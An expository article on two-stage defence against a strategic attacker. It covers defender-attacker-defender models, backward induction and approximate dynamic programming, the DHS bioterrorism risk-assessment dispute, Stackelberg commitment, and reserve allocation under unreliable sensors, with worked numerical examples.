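# Approximate dynamic programming and backward induction for two-stage defence against a strategic attacker

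## What has to be decided, and how to write it down

Two-stage defence against a strategic attacker is a problem in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with the use of limited resources. A defender has a fixed budget. She can spend some of it before an attack, to make the attack less likely to succeed, and keep the rest for limiting the damage afterwards. She does not know beforehand whether she will notice the attack in time, or how well it will work. The attacker studies her preparations, as far as he can see them, and chooses his attack to suit. (The literature usually makes the defender "she" and the attacker "he", which keeps the pronouns apart.)

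The two uses of the budget compete. In a computer network, access controls keep intruders out and clean-up deals with those who get in. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, start from the fact that whatever is spent on prevention is unavailable for clean-up. Missile-defence planners, hospitals and counterterrorism agencies face the same choice.

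Decision analysis models one person choosing under uncertainty, and game theory models opponents who anticipate each other. Dynamic programming connects the stages by solving the chain of decisions backward from the last one.

### The order of play

The defender moves first. She *hardens* some of her targets by committing resources that lower the chance of a successful attack. The attacker sees some or all of the hardening and attacks. Chance then determines how far the attack succeeds and whether the defender learns of it in time. If she does, she spends her *reserve*, the resources she held back, before the losses occur. This sequence is usually called a *defender-attacker-defender model*. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (2010) applies it to bioterrorism, with uncertainty about the attack's execution, detection and consequences.

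Hardening and reserve differ in when the resource takes effect, which may be long after it is paid for. Brown, Carlyle and Wood give two useful examples in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*. Vaccinating health-care workers in advance reduces the damage of an attack whatever anyone does later, so it counts as hardening. A vaccine stockpile is also paid for in advance, but it protects nobody until someone distributes it, so it is a reserve. The defender chooses its size and contents as part of the first decision.

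A *decision* is what a player controls on their turn, and a *random outcome* is what chance controls. The two random outcomes that matter most here are detection and the result of the attack. The *detection probability* is the chance that the defender learns of an attack in time to respond. *Attack effectiveness* is the chance that the attack succeeds, or the share of a target's value that it destroys, given the defences in place. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects later decisions. After an attack, it consists of the remaining reserve, the visible damage and any sensor reports.

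*Loss* measures how bad an outcome is, in deaths, money or hours without power. *Utility* measures how good an outcome is, and can also express an attitude to risk. For example, a government that dreads one disaster more than ten accidents of a tenth the size can choose utilities that reflect this. A *strategy* is a complete rule that gives a decision for every state in which the player might have to move, so the defender's strategy includes her responses to attacks that never happen. A *best response* is the action that is best for a player, given what the other player does. A *belief* is a player's probability distribution over something they cannot observe, such as which target the attacker has hit.

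### The problem as one formula

Let $x$ stand for the hardening, $a$ for the attack, $\omega$ for the random outcome (detection and effectiveness together), $y$ for the response and $L$ for the loss. The defender's problem is then

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\mid x,a}\Big[\min_{y\in Y(x,\omega)} L(x,a,\omega,y)\Big].$$

The defender chooses the hardening that minimises the expected loss, given that the attacker will see it and pick the attack that maximises that loss. The expected loss assumes that, after the random outcome, the defender chooses the response that minimises the loss. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which depend on both the hardening and the attack. The set $Y(x,\omega)$ contains the responses that the defender can make with the reserve. After a missed attack, the only response in the set is to do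 nothing.

The operators are written in the order of the moves but must be evaluated from right to left. The effect of an attack depends on how the defender would respond, so the choice of response is an *inner problem* that the analyst must solve for each candidate attack. The attacker's choice is in turn an inner problem for the hardening decision, the *outer problem*. With 1,000 hardening plans, 50 attacks and four random outcomes, there are 200,000 response problems to solve. *Backward induction* means solving the last decision first, for every situation that could arise, and then using those answers to solve each earlier decision.

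Exchanging the operators can change the answer. Brown and colleagues compare an attacker who releases a pathogen with one who loads it onto a truck. A road block stops the truck whatever the pathogen, so it matters little whether the defender decides on the block before or after she learns which pathogen he chose. Choosing a vaccine before she knows the pathogen is a much worse idea. Brown and colleagues also prove that the order does not affect the optimal value when both sides' decisions are continuous and subject to linear constraints, and the loss is suitably simple. Analysts like continuous decisions because they are easier to compute with, but modelling the attacker's decisions this way can give him more freedom than he really has.

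The formula assumes that a defender who detects an attack also learns which attack it is. If an alarm leaves several possibilities open, she can only minimise her average loss under her belief about which attack occurred. That belief depends on how she expects the attacker to choose, and his choice depends on how he expects her to respond, so their decisions can no longer be nested and solved one at a time.

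The formula also supposes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, set out the more general case, in which each player has separate utilities and separate probabilities. Write $y^*$ for the defender's best response to whatever has happened, $u_A$ for the attacker's utility, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ and $\mathbb{E}_D$ for averages under the attacker's and the defender's probabilities. The attacker chooses

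$$a^*(x)\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[u_A(a,\omega,y^*)\mid x,a\big],$$

and the defender, foreseeing this, chooses $x$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}_D[L(x,a^*(x),\omega,y^*)\mid x,a^*(x)]$. The worst attack for her has given way to the best attack for him.

### The Bellman equation, and what "approximate" means

Dynamic programming has a general way of writing sequential problems, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a single decision-maker who wants to keep costs down, it reads

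$$V_t(s)=\min_{x\in X_t(s)}\Big\{C_t(s,x)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,x\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the *value function*, the expected loss from state $s$ at stage $t$ onward under optimal decisions. The equation sets it equal to the cost $C_t$ of the best present decision plus the expected value of the state that decision leads to. In two-stage defence, the attacker moves between the defender's two decisions. The value function after the attack is the innermost minimisation of the nested formula, so the problem reduces to $\min_x\max_a\mathbb{E}[V_1(S_1)\mid x,a]$.

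Two-stage defence has a last stage, so the calculation can begin there. For the many sequential problems that have no natural last stage, *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a procedure that starts from an arbitrary guess at the value function and updates it until the values stop changing.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of sites. Ten sites, each intact, damaged or destroyed, have 59,049 possible states, and twenty sites have about 3.5 billion. *A General Framework for Bounding Approximate Dynamic Programming Schemes* (2018) notes that this "curse of dimensionality" makes the exact backward calculation impractical for many problems of interest. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022) goes further and calls the exact calculation intractable for any realistic problem. That is fair for a power grid, but too strong for small cases in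 which the defender has only a few options.

Approximate dynamic programming uses an estimate when the exact calculation is too large to carry out. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (Powell, 2019) describes two ways to do this. An analyst can replace the value function with a simpler function that estimates it, or look ahead directly through a simplified model of the future. *Rollout Algorithms and Approximate Dynamic Programming for Bayesian Optimization and Sequential Estimation* (2022) describes *rollout*, a form of looking ahead that takes little computation and uses the value of a known policy in place of the value of the best one. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to rank the decisions correctly.

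### Why an attacker is not a storm

The defender cannot give each attack a fixed probability, because guards at one port may well change which port an attacker chooses. An insurer can do this for floods because a sea wall does not change where the next storm comes ashore. If attack probabilities were fixed, the defender's problem would be simpler, since she could average over attacks and drop the attacker's maximisation.

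*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that the best way to divide a limited resource among sites depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from a strategic attacker. If it comes from chance, the best policy is to concentrate the resource on the sites where it has most effect. A strategic attacker will go wherever the damage is greatest, so the best policy against him is to spread the resource to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. A government that faces both hazards has to balance the two, and Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled that choice with a terrorist whose effort responds to the defence.

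This point was publicly disputed in the case of bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by the risk they posed. Its analysts used an event tree, a tool from nuclear reactor safety studies. An event tree divides a scenario into successive stages and assigns a probability to every branch; multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario. The DHS tree had 17 stages. At some, a terrorist makes a decision (the target, the agent, the means of spreading it), and at others the United States does or does not intercept him. The analysts treated every stage as a random event, with probabilities elicited from experts. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* counts as many as 350 million paths for each agent, built from as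 few as 5,448 distinct probabilities.

That chapter comes from a review by a National Research Council committee (2008), which held that the probability of an intelligent adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It offered three alternatives, including a model by Brown, Carlyle and Wood that appeared as an appendix to the review. In their model the government picks a defence strategy, the terrorist observes it and chooses the attack with the greatest expected damage, and the government then uses whatever countermeasures its earlier investment allows. Experts still estimate resources, capabilities and damage, but they no longer guess what the terrorist will do.

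DHS (2008) replied that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had argued at a 2007 meeting that experts' probabilities could do this. DHS also objected that the proposed alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case. It said they assumed that terrorists know which choices would do the most harm, when the government's own consequence models could not always predict that.

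The first argument does not justify using the event tree to guide spending. An expert can account for a terrorist's cunning in a single number, but that number is valid only for the defences she had in mind, and the aim was to decide which defences to change. She would need a new number for every plan under consideration, and to produce each one she would have to solve the attacker's problem in her head. The objection about worst cases is a good one. Brown and colleagues describe their model as minimising a reasonable upper bound on expected damage, and a bound is a poor forecast of what a particular group will attempt. DHS suggested that such models should use the consequences the terrorist *perceives*.

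Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, took the other side of the dispute but reached a similar conclusion, that the attacker's information is crucial. In their example, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds chooses B, so preparing for B saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for the split. If he can find out beforehand whether B would work, then four times in ten he learns that it would not and turns to A. Preparing for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but the split now saves 576,000, so it becomes the better plan even though the defender knows no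 more about either attack than before.

Modelling the attacker's decisions also makes the problem harder to solve. Brown and colleagues wrote that even two stages of all-or-nothing decisions were difficult to solve, and that three were beyond the technology they had, let alone the 18 in the committee's extended version of the DHS tree. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) write that the analyst can represent terrorists' decisions either as the defender's uncertainties or as the attacker's decisions. The defender can combine these approaches by attaching probabilities to attacks, as long as the probabilities vary with her hardening and come from a model of the attacker's own problem. This is the idea behind the *adversarial risk analysis* of Rios and Rios Insua.

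### What to settle before calculating

An analyst has four questions to answer first, because each answer changes the formula.

1. Who observes what, and when? The attacker may see the hardening but not the reserve, in which case he maximises the wrong quantity. Brown and colleagues point out that this makes no difference if the response would cut every loss by the same percentage, and they would then advertise the reserve in the hope of deterring him. If it works far better against some attacks than others, they conjecture that secrecy pays. Hardening can also give things away, since an attacker may infer from it which sites the defender values or thinks weak. On her side, the analyst must know whether she will observe the attack itself or only an unreliable signal of it.

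2. Whose probabilities go where? The defender's own belong in her expected loss. The attacker's belong in his choice, and if he overrates his weapon he may attack a target that she knows to be safe. Game theorists commonly assume that each player knows the other's probabilities and aims, which Rios and Rios Insua reject as unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides conceal them. The defender can forecast them instead, or follow Brown and Cox and guard against a whole range of possible values.

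3. Do the players' gains and losses mirror each other? If they do, the min-max-min formula applies as it stands. If the attacker cares about publicity, or about the cost of his own operation, the defender needs his utility as well as her loss, and the computation becomes harder.

4. Can the defender bind herself to a response? In the formulas above she cannot: after the attack she does whatever is then best for her, and the attacker counts on it. When losses mirror each other and she learns which attack took place, binding herself would gain her nothing, because her best response is already the one he likes least. It can help when the two want different things. A hospital whose files an extortionist has locked may find it cheapest to pay, and he attacks because he knows this. If the hospital could bind itself beforehand never to pay, he would have no ransom to hope for. To model such a promise,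 the analyst moves the response rule out of the innermost minimisation and into the first decision, where the defender fixes it together with the hardening.

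## Solving a small case exactly by working backward

A problem with two sites and two units of resource is small enough to solve by hand. Site A is worth 10 to the defender and site B is worth 6. She can use each unit to harden a site or hold it in reserve. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at a site with no hardening, 0.4 at a site with one unit and 0.2 at a site with two. With probability $q$ the defender detects the attack and learns which site it hit, and each reserve unit she then sends there halves the loss. Otherwise she learns nothing in time to use the reserve. The attacker sees the hardening and attacks the site where her expected loss is larger.

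A unit of hardening always halves the expected loss at one site, while a unit of reserve halves it at whichever site the attacker picks, but only if the defender detects him.

### The response, the attack, the hardening

The last decision is easy. Once the defender knows where the attack is, she sends the whole reserve there, because it has no other use. (It would have one if she feared a second attack.) With $R$ units in reserve, the response therefore multiplies the expected loss by

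$$m_R=(1-q)+q\left(\tfrac12\right)^R .$$

At $q=0.7$, this factor is 1 with no reserve, 0.65 with one unit and 0.475 with two. The second unit achieves less than the first because the reserve doesn't help in the 30% of cases that she misses.

We next work out the attacker's choice. If a site is worth $v$ and an attack on it succeeds with probability $p$, the defender's expected loss from the attack is $v\,p\,m_R$. Suppose she has hardened A once and held one unit. Her expected loss is then $10\times0.4\times0.65=2.6$ if he attacks A and $6\times0.8\times0.65=3.12$ if he attacks B, so he attacks B. Repeating this calculation for the other five plans completes the table.

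| Plan | Loss if he attacks A | Loss if he attacks B | His choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both units | 3.80 | 2.28 | A | 3.80 |
| Harden A once, hold one | 2.60 | 3.12 | B | **3.12** |
| Harden B once, hold one | 5.20 | 1.56 | A | 5.20 |
| Harden A twice | 2.00 | 4.80 | B | 4.80 |
| Harden A and B once each | 4.00 | 2.40 | A | 4.00 |
| Harden B twice | 8.00 | 1.20 | A | 8.00 |

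The best hardening decision is the one with the smallest number in the last column, which is to harden A once and hold one unit. The defender should then expect an attack on B, the less valuable site.

An analyst who assumes that the attacker always goes for the most valuable site looks only at the column for A, recommends hardening A twice, and forecasts a loss of 2.0. But the attacker sees that A is well guarded and B is open, and attacks B. The defender then loses 4.8 on average, which is worse than if she had hardened nothing.

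Under the best plan, the expected loss is 2.6 at A and 3.12 at B. The defender would like to close this gap by moving a little protection from A to B, but she can only allocate whole units. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, study two sites with a divisible budget and no reserve. They prove that the best allocation is unique and makes the expected losses at the two sites equal, unless one site has the higher expected loss however the defender divides the budget, in which case she spends all of it there. If the units in the present example were divisible, and each fraction of a unit worked in proportion (so that half a unit of hardening multiplied the success probability by $1/\sqrt2$), she would put about 0.76 of a unit into A, 0.02 into B and the rest into reserve. Her expected loss would then be 2.84 at either site.

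Hiding the reserve would gain her nothing here, because the reserve cuts the loss at both sites by the same percentage. Hiding the hardening would help, even if he knows how often she uses each plan but not which one is in force today. If she holds both units about one time in four, and otherwise hardens A once and holds one, her average loss is 2.91 whichever site he attacks, compared with 3.12 when he can see everything. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, note that many models of physical security assume an attacker who knows the odds but not the day's choice. They doubt that this suits a highly adaptive attacker, who may watch what the defender has done and strike before she changes it. Hardening is usually difficult to move from day to day, so 3.12 is the safer figure.

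The timing of moves may affect the exact plan more than the general lessons. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) compares a game in which the defender invests first with one in which both sides move at once, and several conclusions hold in both. For example, cheaper attacks make more facilities vulnerable, and the defender secures all the vulnerable facilities when defence is cheap enough.

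### How the answer moves with detection

The value $q=0.7$ was an assumption, and detection probabilities are often little better than guesses. Leaving $q$ as a symbol shows how far the guess can be wrong before the plan should change. Three of the six plans drop out at once. Hardening A twice costs 4.8 and hardening B twice costs 8, whatever $q$ is. Hardening B once and holding one unit costs $8-4q$, which is never below the 4 that she can guarantee by hardening both sites. The plans that remain have these expected losses:

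- harden both sites: $4$
- harden A once, hold one: $4.8\,(1-\tfrac12 q)=4.8-2.4q$
- hold both: $8\,(1-\tfrac34 q)=8-6q$

Hardening A and holding one unit beats hardening both sites when $4.8-2.4q<4$, that is, when $q>1/3$. Holding both units beats hardening A and holding one when $8-6q<4.8-2.4q$, that is, when $q>8/9$. So the defender hardens both sites if detection is poor, splits her units between A and the reserve over the middle range, and keeps both in reserve only if she expects to detect about nine attacks in ten. At each threshold the two neighbouring plans are equally good.

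The estimate of 0.7 is far from either threshold, so a small error in it would not change the best plan. A defender who is unsure about $q$ and wants the lowest expected loss can use her average estimate, because each plan's loss is linear in $q$ and the attacker's target under each plan does not depend on $q$. She may also care how much a wrong estimate could increase her loss. Across all values of $q$ from 0 to 1, the middle plan's expected loss is at most 0.8 above that of the best plan, compared with 2 for hardening both and 4 for holding both. A defender who puts $q$ at 0.95 and holds both expects a loss 0.22 lower than under the middle plan, but if $q$ is really 0.6, her expected loss is 1.04 higher.

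The same lines give the value of better sensors. Raising detection from 20% to 30% of attacks saves her nothing, because she has no reserve to send. Between the thresholds, ten extra percentage points of detection save her 0.24, and above the upper threshold they save 0.60. An organisation that lets one department buy the sensors and another set the reserve can easily miss that the value of better sensors depends on the reserve.

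Detection can also be part of the first decision. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks*, model an attacker who tampers with traffic lights. (They cite two Los Angeles traffic employees who allegedly reprogrammed the lights at four intersections during a 2006 strike, causing long queues into the airport.) The operator first sets the sensitivity of her attack detectors, the attacker then takes over a limited number of signals and changes their timing, and the operator finally retimes the signals she still controls. Here detection is a matter of delay. If $T$ is normal congestion, $T_A$ congestion under attack and $T_M$ congestion after the retiming, the attack does damage equal to

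$$(T_A-T)\,\Delta_D+(T_M-T)\,\Delta_M,$$

where $\Delta_D$ is the time until detection and $\Delta_M$ the time from then until traffic returns to normal. More sensitive detectors shorten $\Delta_D$ but raise more false alarms, which cost staff time. The solution again runs from the last stage to the first. With many intersections there are far too many combinations for a table, and Laszka and colleagues use heuristic searches, which look for good settings without guaranteeing the best.

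### How it moves with attack effectiveness

The example used 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for attack effectiveness. Multiplying all three by the same factor multiplies every entry in the table by that factor, so the ranking doesn't change. A defender who thinks her experts overstate these values, all by the same factor, therefore has no reason to change her plan, though she should expect a smaller loss.

The figure of 0.2 for a site with two units of hardening does not affect the best plan either. Even if two units made a site invulnerable, the attacker would go to the other one, and hardening A twice would still lead to a loss of 4.8. With the other inputs unchanged, the same plan remains best if the figure for an open site, set here at 0.8, is anywhere from about 0.55 to 1. Below that range, an open site is not much more exposed than a hardened one, and the defender should hold both units.

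The best plan is most sensitive to $p_1$, the attacker's probability of success at a site with one unit of hardening. With $q$ kept at 0.7, hardening both sites gives an expected loss of $10p_1$, hardening A and holding one unit gives the greater of $6.5p_1$ and 3.12, and holding both units gives 3.8. Hardening both is best if $p_1$ is below 0.312, and holding both is best if it is above about 0.585. In between, the original plan of hardening A and holding one unit is best, although the attacker switches from B to A once $p_1$ passes 0.48. An expert who is asked for one more careful estimate should therefore estimate $p_1$.

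Testing one number at a time can make a plan look more robust than it is. The original plan is still best at $p_1=0.35$ with $q=0.7$, and at $p_1=0.4$ with $q=0.5$. With both changes, however, hardening both sites costs 3.5 and the original plan costs 3.6. For values of $p_1$ near 0.4, the lower detection threshold is $2-\tfrac{25}{6}p_1$. It rises from 0.13 to 0.54 as $p_1$ falls from 0.45 to 0.35, so a modest disagreement about locks and fences can change the conclusion about sensors.

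### When the defender could bind herself

The defender would gain nothing from a binding promise in the two-site example, but working backward can produce the wrong plan when the two sides want different things.

Suppose an intruder can break into a company's network and copy data to sell. If the company keeps the network running while it removes him, it loses 4 and he gains 3. If it shuts the network down at once, he gets no data and loses 1, but lost business brings the company's total loss to 5. If he stays out, both sides get 0.

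After a break-in, the defender loses 4 if she leaves the network running and 5 if she shuts it down, so she leaves it running. The intruder foresees this and attacks, expecting to gain 3. Backward induction therefore predicts an attack and a loss of 4 for the defender. If she instead commits beforehand to shutting the network down after any break-in, the intruder would lose 1 by attacking, so he stays out and she loses nothing. The commitment must be binding because, after a break-in, she would do better to leave the network running.

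Backward induction cannot find this plan because its central assumption is Bellman's *principle of optimality*, which requires the rest of a plan to be the best way to continue from whatever situation the plan has led to. That principle holds for a single decision-maker facing chance. But if an intruder knows in advance how the defender will respond, her response influences whether he comes. Backward induction ignores this influence because it starts from the break-in, when her response can no longer affect that decision.

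In a *Stackelberg game*, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) responds. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, used a small two-stage game to examine commitments that depend on the state. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, concluded from that work that the principle of optimality holds for the follower as long as the leader keeps to her plan, but that in general it fails for the leader. If she is free to reconsider, she will change the plan whenever a new one would leave her better off from that point on. She may do so again at the next opportunity, so that only the first step of each plan takes effect.

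*Stackelberg stopping games* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of the temptation in a friendlier setting. A sponsor can end a project, and a developer can walk away from it. The developer will stay only if the sponsor funds the project to the end. She would rather do that than have him leave at once, so she promises to fund it. But halfway through, if the developer is still working, she does better by stopping than by continuing. If he expects her to stop then, he leaves on the first day, and she ends up with less than she would have had by funding the project to the end.

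How an analyst should respond to this depends on whether the commitment is real. If it is not, she should look for a plan that the leader will never want to revise. Cruz defines such a plan by allowing, at each stage, only continuations that the players will still want to follow at the next. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* that this amounts to solving a series of one-step leader-follower games from the last stage to the first. This is the method used for the two sites, and it gives the loss of 4 for the network.

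If the commitment is real, the leader chooses her response rule as part of her first decision. Dynamic programming can still help in a longer game if the state has one more component. Zhang and Zhou add the payoff the follower can expect from then on. The leader's later decisions must then give him the payoff her earlier ones led him to expect, and the calculation can again proceed stage by stage. In the network example, the extra component would record that a break-in must give the intruder a payoff below 0, which rules out leaving the network running.

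The usual objection, and a strong one, is that many such promises are not credible. An intruder who knows the company's costs will reason that nobody shuts down a network to punish a theft that has already happened. But he can be deterred without being certain that she will do it. If he believes she will shut down with probability $s$, he expects to gain $3-4s$, so he stays out if $s$ is above three-quarters. The defender can also make the promise credible by arranging a penalty for breaking it. Shutting down costs her only 1 more than carrying on, so any penalty above 1 is enough. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) proposes an outside body that imposes such penalties. In a game that the same firms play repeatedly, this body reduces the leader's payoff in the round after she defects. A regulator or an insurer might do this for a network. An automatic cut-off would remove the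 decision from her altogether, but it deters the intruder only if he knows about it and believes she cannot switch it off.

Binding promises are risky because some attackers will attack anyway. If a share $e$ of them do so, the defender's expected loss is $5e$ with the promise and 4 without it, so the promise leaves her worse off once $e$ exceeds 0.8. This threshold is high here only because breaking in is so attractive when she makes no promise. Estimating $e$ when the attacker's aims are unknown is a separate problem.

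Zhang and colleagues study defenders who cannot tell whether an intruder has stolen the keys that protect their servers, and who therefore replace the keys from time to time. The intruder sees every replacement. The defender can do better by announcing a schedule first than in an equilibrium where neither side leads, and Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm based on dynamic programming that finds a nearly optimal schedule. An intruder has far less reason to doubt that a company will change its keys every month, which is routine maintenance, than that it will carry out a threat to close the business for a day.

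The defender can also invest until she would choose the threatened response anyway. A backup system that cut the total cost of a break-in with a shutdown from 5 to 3.9 would make her shut down willingly, which would keep the intruder out. It would be worth buying at any price below 4, even though she would never use it. Ordinary backward induction finds this plan because the backup system changes her best response to a break-in.

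*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats deterrence in a similar way. The defender first buys the ability to find flaws in her system before the attacker does and the ability to repair it after a compromise. The attacker observes both and decides how much effort to put into searching. Suppose that she finds a given flaw at rate $m$ and repairs a compromised system at rate $\mu$. Each unit of his effort costs $c$ and adds $r$ to his own rate of discovery, and a compromise earns him $g$ per unit of time. If all the rates are constant, effort $a$ wins him the race with probability $ra/(ra+m)$, and a win brings him $g/\mu$ on average. His first unit of effort then pays for itself only if $gr/(m\mu)>c$. He gives up entirely when

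$$m\mu\ge \frac{gr}{c}.$$

Doubling the speed of repair deters the attacker exactly as much as doubling the speed of discovery, so the defender can buy whichever is cheaper. She doesn't need to commit to repairs in advance, because she would want to repair a compromised system anyway.

### When both sides invest first

*Two-Stage Invest–Defend Game* (Yolmeh and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2019, *Decision Analysis*) models an attacker who can build up his abilities, which are fixed in the examples above. In the first stage, the defender divides investment in her defences among several target sites, and the attacker does the same with investment in his means of attack. Together these investments determine the detection probability at each site. In the second stage, she chooses which site to defend and he chooses which to attack. The paper considers investment with and without a fixed budget, and the second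 stage is either a *maximal damage* game or an *infiltration/harassment* game.

The game is still solved backward, but the last step is no longer a single best response, because in the second stage the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice. If the attacker could predict the defender's choice, it would attack another site. Both sides therefore choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither a better option. The analyst has to find those probabilities for every combination of investments before working out how each side should invest. Yolmeh and Baykal-Gürsoy prove that each game has a unique solution under budget constraints, and they give an explicit formula for the solution of the infiltration/harassment version.

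One of their findings is, surprisingly, that when the defender invests more in a site, both she and the attacker become less likely to choose it in the second stage. A simplified version with the two sites from before, worth 10 and 6, shows why. Suppose the defender guards one site and stops an attack there with probability 0.8, while an attack on the unguarded site always succeeds. She makes the two targets equally attractive by guarding A with probability 0.69, and he attacks A with probability 0.38. Now suppose investment at A raises her chance of stopping an attack there from 0.8 to 1. A needs less guarding to be as unattractive as B, so she guards it with probability 0.59. Guarding A is also more effective, so he attacks it less often, with probability 0.32. Her expected loss falls from 4.5 to 4.05. More investment by the attacker makes both sides more likely to choose the site.

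Efficiency has a similar effect on spending. In equilibrium, both sides invest less when the defender's spending is more effective and more when the attacker's is. A defender who finds a cheaper way to protect her sites can therefore save money directly, and save more because the attacker scales back.

Yolmeh and Baykal-Gürsoy also apply the model to real data to compute recommended investments and defence probabilities, but they do not test whether attackers behave as the model assumes. The attacker's penalty for a failed attack is important for how the defender should divide her money and guards. She uses the second stage to make up for gaps left by the first, covering the most important of the sites that received little or no investment with a relatively high probability. As the attacker's budget grows, she moves investment from the less important sites to the more important ones.

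## Responding when sensors are unreliable

So far the defender has either learned exactly which site the attacker hit or learned nothing. Most real sensors give her only partial information. An intrusion detector raises alarms over harmless traffic and misses some intruders, so after an alarm she still has to judge how likely an attack is.

An unreliable sensor has a *true-positive rate*, the probability of an alarm when there is an attack, and a *false-positive rate*, the probability of an alarm when there is none. In a network of 1,000 computers, each with a 0.3 chance of being compromised, about 300 are compromised and 700 are clean. A detector with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 raises an alarm for about 240 of the compromised computers and 70 of the clean ones. About 240 of the 310 alarms are therefore genuine, so an alarm raises the defender's belief that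 a computer is compromised from 0.3 to 0.77. Of the 690 computers without an alarm, about 60 are compromised, so the absence of an alarm lowers her belief to 0.09.

*Bayes' rule* is the general formula. With a prior probability $\gamma$, a true-positive rate $\tau$ and a false-positive rate $\phi$,

$$\Pr(\text{compromised}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\tau\gamma}{\tau\gamma+\phi(1-\gamma)}.$$

When there is no alarm, the update uses $1-\tau$ and $1-\phi$ in place of $\tau$ and $\phi$. The prior matters as much as the sensor. If only one computer in a hundred is compromised, the same alarm raises the defender's belief that this computer is compromised to only 0.07. This is awkward against a strategic attacker, because the prior depends on what he decides to do.

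### Dividing the reserve after the alarms

The simpler case is an attacker whose effort is fixed. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn work it out for a network of $n$ computers in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*. The defender has a budget $X$ and spends $x_i$ of it on hardening computer $i$, against an attacker's effort $Y_i$. The probability that he compromises it is

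$$\gamma_i=\frac{Y_i}{Y_i+x_i},$$

which economists know as a contest formula. He always succeeds against a computer with no hardening, and succeeds half the time when the two sides spend equally. Each computer's sensor then gives an alarm or stays silent, the defender updates her belief from $\gamma_i$ to $\hat\gamma_i$, and she divides the reserve $R=X-\sum x_i$ among the computers. A compromised computer that receives $r_i$ takes an average time of $1+\varepsilon_i/(\delta_i+r_i)$ to recover. Here $\delta_i$ is the clean-up capacity it already has, and $\varepsilon_i$ sets how much time the reserve can save. If each unit of time costs $v_i$, her expected cost after the signals is

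$$\sum_i v_i\,\hat\gamma_i\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\delta_i+r_i}\right).$$

Backward induction starts with the division of the reserve. A little more reserve at computer $i$ saves $v_i\hat\gamma_i\varepsilon_i/(\delta_i+r_i)^2$ per unit, and at the best division this saving is the same at every computer that receives anything. It follows that

$$r_i=\frac{\sqrt{v_i\hat\gamma_i\varepsilon_i}}{\sum_{k\in K}\sqrt{v_k\hat\gamma_k\varepsilon_k}}\Big(R+\sum_{k\in K}\delta_k\Big)-\delta_i,$$

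where $K$ is the set of computers that receive something. The rest get nothing.

Because of the square root, the defender divides the reserve more evenly than she would in proportion to her beliefs. Suppose two identical computers have no existing clean-up capacity, and she believes they are compromised with probabilities 0.77 and 0.09. The first probability is almost nine times the second, but she sends the first computer only about three times as much. The second computer, which raised no alert, still gets about a quarter of the reserve because the first units sent to either computer do the most good.

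The hardening decision is much more difficult to compute than the response. With $n$ computers, each either silent or not, there are $2^n$ possible patterns of signals, and the cost of a hardening plan is an average over all of them. Ten computers have 1,024 patterns and thirty have more than a billion. The average cost is also not convex in the hardening, so a numerical search can stop at a plan that is better than all nearby plans but not the best overall. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues have a formula for the response but must search numerically for the hardening plan.

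### Do better sensors call for more hardening?

They conclude that better sensors should lead the defender to harden more and hold less in reserve. In the two-site example, she did the opposite, hardening both sites when detection was poor and keeping both units in reserve when detection was nearly certain.

In the two-site example, the reserve does nothing after a missed attack, so a defender with poor detection has little use for one. In the network model, she always uses the reserve, and the sensors only help her decide where. If they are useless, she spreads it over every computer, and some of it still reaches the compromised ones. Better sensors reduce waste, so a smaller reserve can have the same effect. No reserve can remove all of the loss, because recovery takes at least one unit of time. Only hardening reduces the part that remains.

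An example with two identical computers illustrates the size of the effect. The budget is 10, the attacker's effort is 1 on each computer, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$. The best total spending on hardening is 6.7 with useless sensors and 7.3 with perfect ones.

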